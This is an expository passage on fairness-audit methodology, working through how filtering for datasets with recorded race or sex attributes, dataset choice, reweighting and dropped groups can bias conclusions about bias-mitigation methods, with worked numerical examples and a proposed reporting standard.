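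Studies in other fields have found that results on small benchmarks can depend on which datasets are chosen. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of algorithms that learn how to act in an environment, drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes, from 10 to 20 datasets. It found subsets that favoured different algorithms, and these were as large as the benchmarks used in earlier studies. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) describes similar results elsewhere as a "benchmark lottery". A fairness researcher who can choose from 44 datasets could probably find five that favour a preferred method, and might do so without meaning to. Using larger collections or fixing the selection rule in advance makes this harder.

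In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) studied seven algorithms that look for unusual records. The algorithms' rankings became more stable as the number of datasets grew, but the gain levelled off because other choices in the experiment also added uncertainty. Still, changing the datasets could not easily make a consistently poor algorithm competitive. If fairness methods behave similarly, benchmarks should be better at showing which methods to avoid than which one is best.

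A stable overall ranking can also hide large differences between kinds of data. When *STRABLE* compared the third of its tables with the fewest words per cell to the third with the most, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a tau of about 0.09. The overall ranking was stable because any two random halves of the collection contained a similar mix of tables, but it could badly mislead someone whose own table is full of long text. Similarly, splitting a fairness collection in half can show how much the ranking depends on the particular datasets drawn, but not whether it would hold for the kinds of data that the attribute filter excludes from both halves.

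## Whether missing attributes bias the conclusions

Adding more datasets with recorded attributes makes a study's average more precise, but the average will still be biased if mitigation methods work better or worse on datasets that record race or sex than on those that don't.

### The size of the bias

Li's formula gives the size of the error. Here $W$ is the share of relevant datasets without recorded attributes, and $\Delta_O$ and $\Delta_U$ are a method's average effects on the gap in datasets with and without them. A researcher who applies the attribute filter sees only $\Delta_O$, so the filtered average minus the true one is

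$$\Delta_O - \left[(1-W)\Delta_O + W\Delta_U\right] = W(\Delta_O - \Delta_U).$$

Suppose 30 of 100 datasets record the attribute, and a method narrows the gap by an average of 0.06 in those 30 but widens it by an average of 0.01 in the other 70. The average reduction across all 100 is 0.3 × 0.06 − 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.011. Averaging only the 30 datasets makes the reduction look more than five times as large as it is.

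Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people who don't answer. For surveys of welfare recipients, the National Academies give the bias as the nonresponse rate times the difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' averages. In another text, on nonresponse in general, they note that a person's chance of being included depends on both being selected and responding. Similarly, a dataset is included in an audit only if someone has recorded the attribute and a researcher picks the dataset, and either step can cause bias.

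The usual margin of error doesn't account for this bias. If the method's effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 between datasets, 30 datasets give a margin of about ±0.04, so the researcher would report an effect between −0.10 and −0.02, which excludes the true value of −0.011. With 300 datasets out of 1,000 in the same proportions, the margin would shrink to ±0.01 around the same wrong estimate.

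Recording attributes in more datasets may not reduce the bias either. Suppose that 20 of the 70 excluded datasets have the same effect as the original 30, −0.06, and the other 50 have an effect of +0.038. If only those 20 are added because they are the easiest to add, half of all datasets pass the filter, but their average effect is still −0.06 and the bias is still −0.049.

The ranking of methods can be correct even when their estimated effects are badly wrong. Suppose a second method changes the gap by −0.04 in the 30 datasets and +0.03 in the 70. The first method is better by 0.02 in both sets, so the filtered data still give the correct ranking. But the second method's average across all 100 datasets is +0.009, so a developer who chose it as an acceptable runner-up would, on average, widen the gap slightly.

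### Datasets chosen for their gaps

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Lenders that must record race may already have dealt with their worst gaps, which would leave a mitigation method less to correct. Researchers can create the opposite bias through their choice of datasets, as when Feffer and colleagues added ones that already contained a disparity. The size of the starting gap matters. Narla found that a threshold method usually narrowed large gaps and often widened very small ones.

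Suppose half of all relevant datasets have large gaps, which a method narrows by 0.10, and half are near parity, where it widens the gap by 0.02. On average, the method narrows the gap by 0.04. A researcher who picks ten datasets with large gaps and three near parity will find an average narrowing of about 0.07.

Choosing datasets by their measured gap can also mislead researchers, because some gaps are large only by chance. Suppose many small datasets each have 75 people from each of two groups, whose true approval rates are 45 and 35 percent. The measured gap will vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. About one dataset in ten will show a gap above 0.20, and the average measured gap in those will be 0.24. If a researcher keeps only those datasets and then tests a useless method on new people from the same populations, the gap will fall back to about 0.10, and the method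 will seem to have removed more than half of it. The researcher can catch this mistake by testing a model without the method on the same new people, because its gap will fall too.

### Reweighting by type of dataset

The obvious way to correct for missing attributes is to give more weight to underrepresented types of dataset. Suppose the 100 datasets are either census-like or commercial. The researcher knows how many of each type there are but can measure effects only in datasets that record the attributes. The table also includes the effects the researcher can't measure.

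| Type | With attributes | Effect | Without attributes | Effect (unseen) | All datasets | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census-like | 24 | −0.07 | 14 | −0.03 | 38 | −0.055 |
| Commercial | 6 | −0.02 | 56 | +0.02 | 62 | +0.016 |

Weighting the two measured effects by the types' true shares gives

$$0.38 \times (-0.07) + 0.62 \times (-0.02) = -0.039.$$

The reweighted estimate is closer to −0.011 than the original −0.06 was, but most of the error remains. Reweighting corrected the mix of dataset types but couldn't correct for differences within each type. For example, the method narrows gaps in commercial datasets with recorded attributes and widens them in those without.

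The reweighting also reduces precision. Six commercial datasets now carry 62 percent of the weight, so the 30 datasets are only as informative as about 14 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting gives the right answer, apart from chance, under two conditions:

1. Within each type, whether a dataset has recorded attributes is unrelated to the method's effect.
2. Every type in the target population includes some datasets with recorded attributes.

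Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, calls the equivalent conditions for policy trials "external unconfoundedness" and "external overlap". The example fails the first condition. It would also fail the second if the target population included advertising platforms, none of which recorded viewers' race, because giving banks more weight would not show what happens on the platforms.

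Splitting "commercial" into car loans, credit cards, insurance and hiring makes the first condition more plausible, because the datasets within each type are then more alike. But it also makes the second condition harder to meet, because there are only six commercial datasets and some of the new types could easily have none.

Allcott's study shows how reweighting can fail even with far better data than fairness researchers have. It concerns Opower, a company that helps American electricity utilities send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Opower had run 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed records from the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101.

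Households at the first ten sites cut their electricity use by an average of 1.7 percent. After Allcott reweighted them to resemble the households at the later sites, he still predicted savings of about 1.67 percent at the later sites. The actual figure was 1.26 percent. Adjusting for the same household characteristics with a regression did worse, predicting about 1.92 percent. Predicted and actual savings were uncorrelated across individual sites.

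Part of the explanation is that the early utilities differed in ways the household records didn't capture well. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters. Similarly, a loan file may not show how careful the lender is about discrimination. Energy letters are very different from credit scoring, so the study can't show how large the bias is in fairness research, but it does show that ten sites and good covariates aren't enough to rule it out.

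### Filtering compared with guessing

Another of Allcott's results is more favorable to the filter. Randomized trials at other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-randomized estimates from the site itself, so good measurements from elsewhere can be more informative than poor local ones.

Suppose a researcher keeps the excluded datasets and guesses people's groups, and the guesses produce an average error of $e$ in the method's measured effect in those datasets. The error in the overall average is then $We$, while the bias formula gives an error of $W(\Delta_O - \Delta_U)$ if the datasets are excluded. Guessing is therefore more accurate whenever $e$ is smaller in size than $\Delta_O - \Delta_U$, the difference in effect between the two kinds of dataset.

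In the example, the difference between the two kinds of dataset is 0.07. If guesses are 85 percent accurate and the mistakes are random, as in the earlier lender example, each measured effect shrinks by 30 percent. The researcher would then measure +0.007 instead of +0.01 in the 70 excluded datasets, and the overall average would be −0.013, very close to the truth. But mistakes related to the decisions can distort a gap by far more than 0.07, and then the filter is safer. Settling the dispute for a particular field requires knowing both the error from guessing and the difference between the two kinds of dataset. The error from guessing is much easier to estimate, because researchers can hide a recorded attribute and try to guess it.

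### Groups and rows left out of a dataset

Even when a dataset records race, an audit may leave out some of the people in it. Simson, Fabris and Kern found 69 publications that used COMPAS and could reconstruct how 59 of them handled race. One publication kept all six of the dataset's racial categories, 38 dropped the people in some categories, and 20 merged categories. Of the 59, 53 ended up with only two groups. Only the publication that kept all six categories had separate groups for Asian and Native American defendants.

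For a fixed set of predictions, dropping or merging groups can never increase the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If the researcher drops a group, the highest remaining rate can't be higher than before and the lowest can't be lower. If the researcher merges two groups, the new rate lies between the two old ones. So these choices either leave the measured gap alone or make the model look fairer. (Dropping people before training also changes the model, and then the gap can move either way.)

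Auditors who drop very small groups are responding to a real difficulty, because the rates for those groups are mostly noise. If a model flags three of seven Asian defendants as high risk, the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's rate runs from about 16 to 75 percent. Simson, Fabris and Kern recommend keeping the small groups and reporting that uncertainty. This seems better than deleting them, since readers who see only two groups may not realise there were six, and an interval that wide at least shows them that the audit provides almost no information about Asian defendants.

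Researchers also drop rows because some other value is missing, such as a person's income or education. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, deleted values from three popular fairness datasets and compared dropping the incomplete rows with several ways of filling them in. Dropping the rows gave the fairest results on average. Fairness did not change significantly when values were missing more often for disadvantaged people rather than at random.

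A smaller gap among the rows that remain after deletion doesn't mean that everyone is treated more fairly. Similarly, a 2021 study found smaller gaps among people with missing values, but Bhatti and colleagues note that these people may do badly whatever their group. If a lender approves 60 and 40 percent of two groups with complete records, the gap is 20 percentage points. If it approves 10 and 5 percent of those with incomplete records, the gap is 5 points, even though one group is twice as likely as the other to get a loan.

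Bhatti's team assumed that everyone's protected attribute was known, so their results bear on the attribute filter only indirectly.

### Tomar's experiment with hidden labels

Tomar tested the effect of missing attributes directly by hiding race and sex labels in census data. The experiment used four of the Folktables prediction tasks and five candidate methods: a plain model, two methods that add blended records to the training data, one that reweights people, and one that sets separate thresholds for each group. An automatic rule recommended one of the five, and Tomar checked whether the recommendation changed after hiding some or all of the labels from the methods.

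It changed in 37.3 percent of 22,400 comparisons. On its own this looks like strong evidence that missing labels distort audits. But when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8 percent of cases. (If the rule picked one of the five methods at random each time, the figure would be 80 percent.)

The two figures aren't quite comparable. When Tomar hid labels, the people in the data stayed the same, whereas each rerun also drew a new sample of people. Reruns with the same people would probably have changed the recommendation less often, and hiding labels might then, in some cases, have changed it more often than rerunning the audit. Tomar acknowledges this and claims only that hiding labels disturbed the recommendation less than repeating the whole audit did.

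The share of recommendations that changed rose from 20.1 percent with 80 percent of labels available to 42.2 percent with 10 percent available. When half the labels were available at random, 29.5 percent of recommendations changed, compared with 36.5 percent when smaller groups lost their labels more often.

With no labels at, all, the audit's recommendation changed in 60.2 percent of cases, above the baseline for reruns. Much of this came from counting identical models as different recommendations. Two of the methods have no effect without labels, so their predictions exactly matched the plain model's. An alphabetical tie-breaker then chose among the three, and the audit counted a new name as a new recommendation. Treating the three as one model reduced the figure to 43.7 percent.

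The attribute filter could still bias the conclusions. Tomar hid the labels from the mitigation methods but used the true labels to measure the gaps and choose the best method. An auditor whose data lack the attribute can't do either. The experiment also compares the same census data with and without labels, so it can't detect the bias that arises if car loan files differ from census data in other ways, and it provides no estimate of $\Delta_U$ in the formula.

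### Tomar's reporting standard

Tomar proposes nine items that every audit with incomplete labels should report.

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | 1. Every method it could have recommended |
| | 2. The selection rule, including any limit on lost accuracy and the tie-breaker |
| | 3. Methods that make identical predictions with the available labels |
| What is the comparison worth? | 4. How often the result changes between reruns with all labels present |
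| | 5. The share of people whose labels are available, and the number unknown |
| | 6. Whether labels are missing at random or more often for some groups |
| Who bears the cost? | 7. Gaps between combined groups, such as race and sex together |
| | 8. Accuracy for the worst-served group, next to overall accuracy |
| | 9. Which group is worst served, and how often that changes |

The threshold method shows why the second item matters. In 94.2 percent of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it also widened the matching gap between combined groups or reduced accuracy for the worst-served combined group. But almost all of these models lost so much accuracy that Tomar's main selection rule would have rejected them. Among those the rule would have accepted, the figure was 61.7 percent. Tomar couldn't distinguish this from the 55.0 percent for plain models when only the random seed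 changed.

The eighth item prevents a different misreading, that the threshold method harmed only a minority. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the worst-served combined group and overall, so it made the model worse for nearly everyone.

New York City's rules for hiring tools already require some of this, including results for combined groups and the number of people whose group is unknown. Tomar knows of no standard that covers the third, fourth or ninth item.

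The fourth is probably the most useful, but it's hard to apply for the auditors who need it most. Tomar says the standard requires no demographic data that an institution doesn't already hold, but an institution missing many labels can't do a rerun with all labels present. A bank that knows the race of 30 percent of its customers could do the reruns on those customers alone, but it would have to assume that the rest are similar. Tomar hasn't yet tested the standard with the regulators and buyers who would read such reports.

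### A direct test

The missing number is a method's average effect in datasets without recorded attributes. The most direct way to get it is to add the attributes to some of them:

1. List the datasets in the target population that the filter excludes, such as the car loan files of every lender in a country.
2. Draw a random sample of them.
3. Ask the people in those datasets for their race, sex or other attribute, with their consent.
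4. Run the same plain model and mitigation method on the sampled datasets and on those that passed the filter.
5. Subtract one average effect from the other and multiply by the share of datasets excluded.

The random sample is essential. If researchers took whichever lenders volunteered, they would be back to comparing careful lenders with other careful lenders.

The test would have to be fairly large. If the true difference is 0.07 and effects vary across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.10, researchers with 30 ordinary fairness datasets would need to add attributes to about 35 excluded datasets to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the difference is only 0.03, no number of newly completed datasets would be enough, because the average over the original 30 is too imprecise.

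People who decline to answer create the same bias within the group that was asked. Researchers can partly check for this because the lender knows which applicants it approved and which borrowers repaid, including those who didn't answer. If rejected applicants respond half as often as approved ones, researchers can reweight the answers, under the same two conditions as before.

Researchers would also have to send their code to the lender and get back only the totals, because the EU's new Article 4a bars a lender from passing such data to a university.

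Education researchers have used a related design that needs no new data. Bell, Orr and colleagues (2012), in *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively*, started with the effect of a reading programme in every school district in 15 states. They then recalculated the effect using only the districts that had taken part in each of 12 other studies, which had chosen their sites deliberately. The difference between each result and the effect across all districts is the bias from choosing sites that way.

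Fairness researchers could use data on American mortgages, where most large lenders have to report applicants' race, to measure the bias from how researchers pick datasets. They could compare a method's average effect across all of those lenders with its effect at the kinds of lender whose data usually reach public repositories. This comparison couldn't measure the bias from who records attributes, because every lender in it records race.

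Simson, Fabris and Kern call for data donation campaigns, in which people volunteer their records and attributes such as religion or disability. They acknowledge that these campaigns would need ethical review, trusted partners, meaningful consent and secure access controls. The campaigns could produce the first good datasets on groups that fairness research has ignored. To also test whether using only datasets with recorded attributes biases the conclusions of audits, a campaign would have to recruit people from a random sample of existing datasets rather than from the general public. This would be slower and would probably attract fewer donors.
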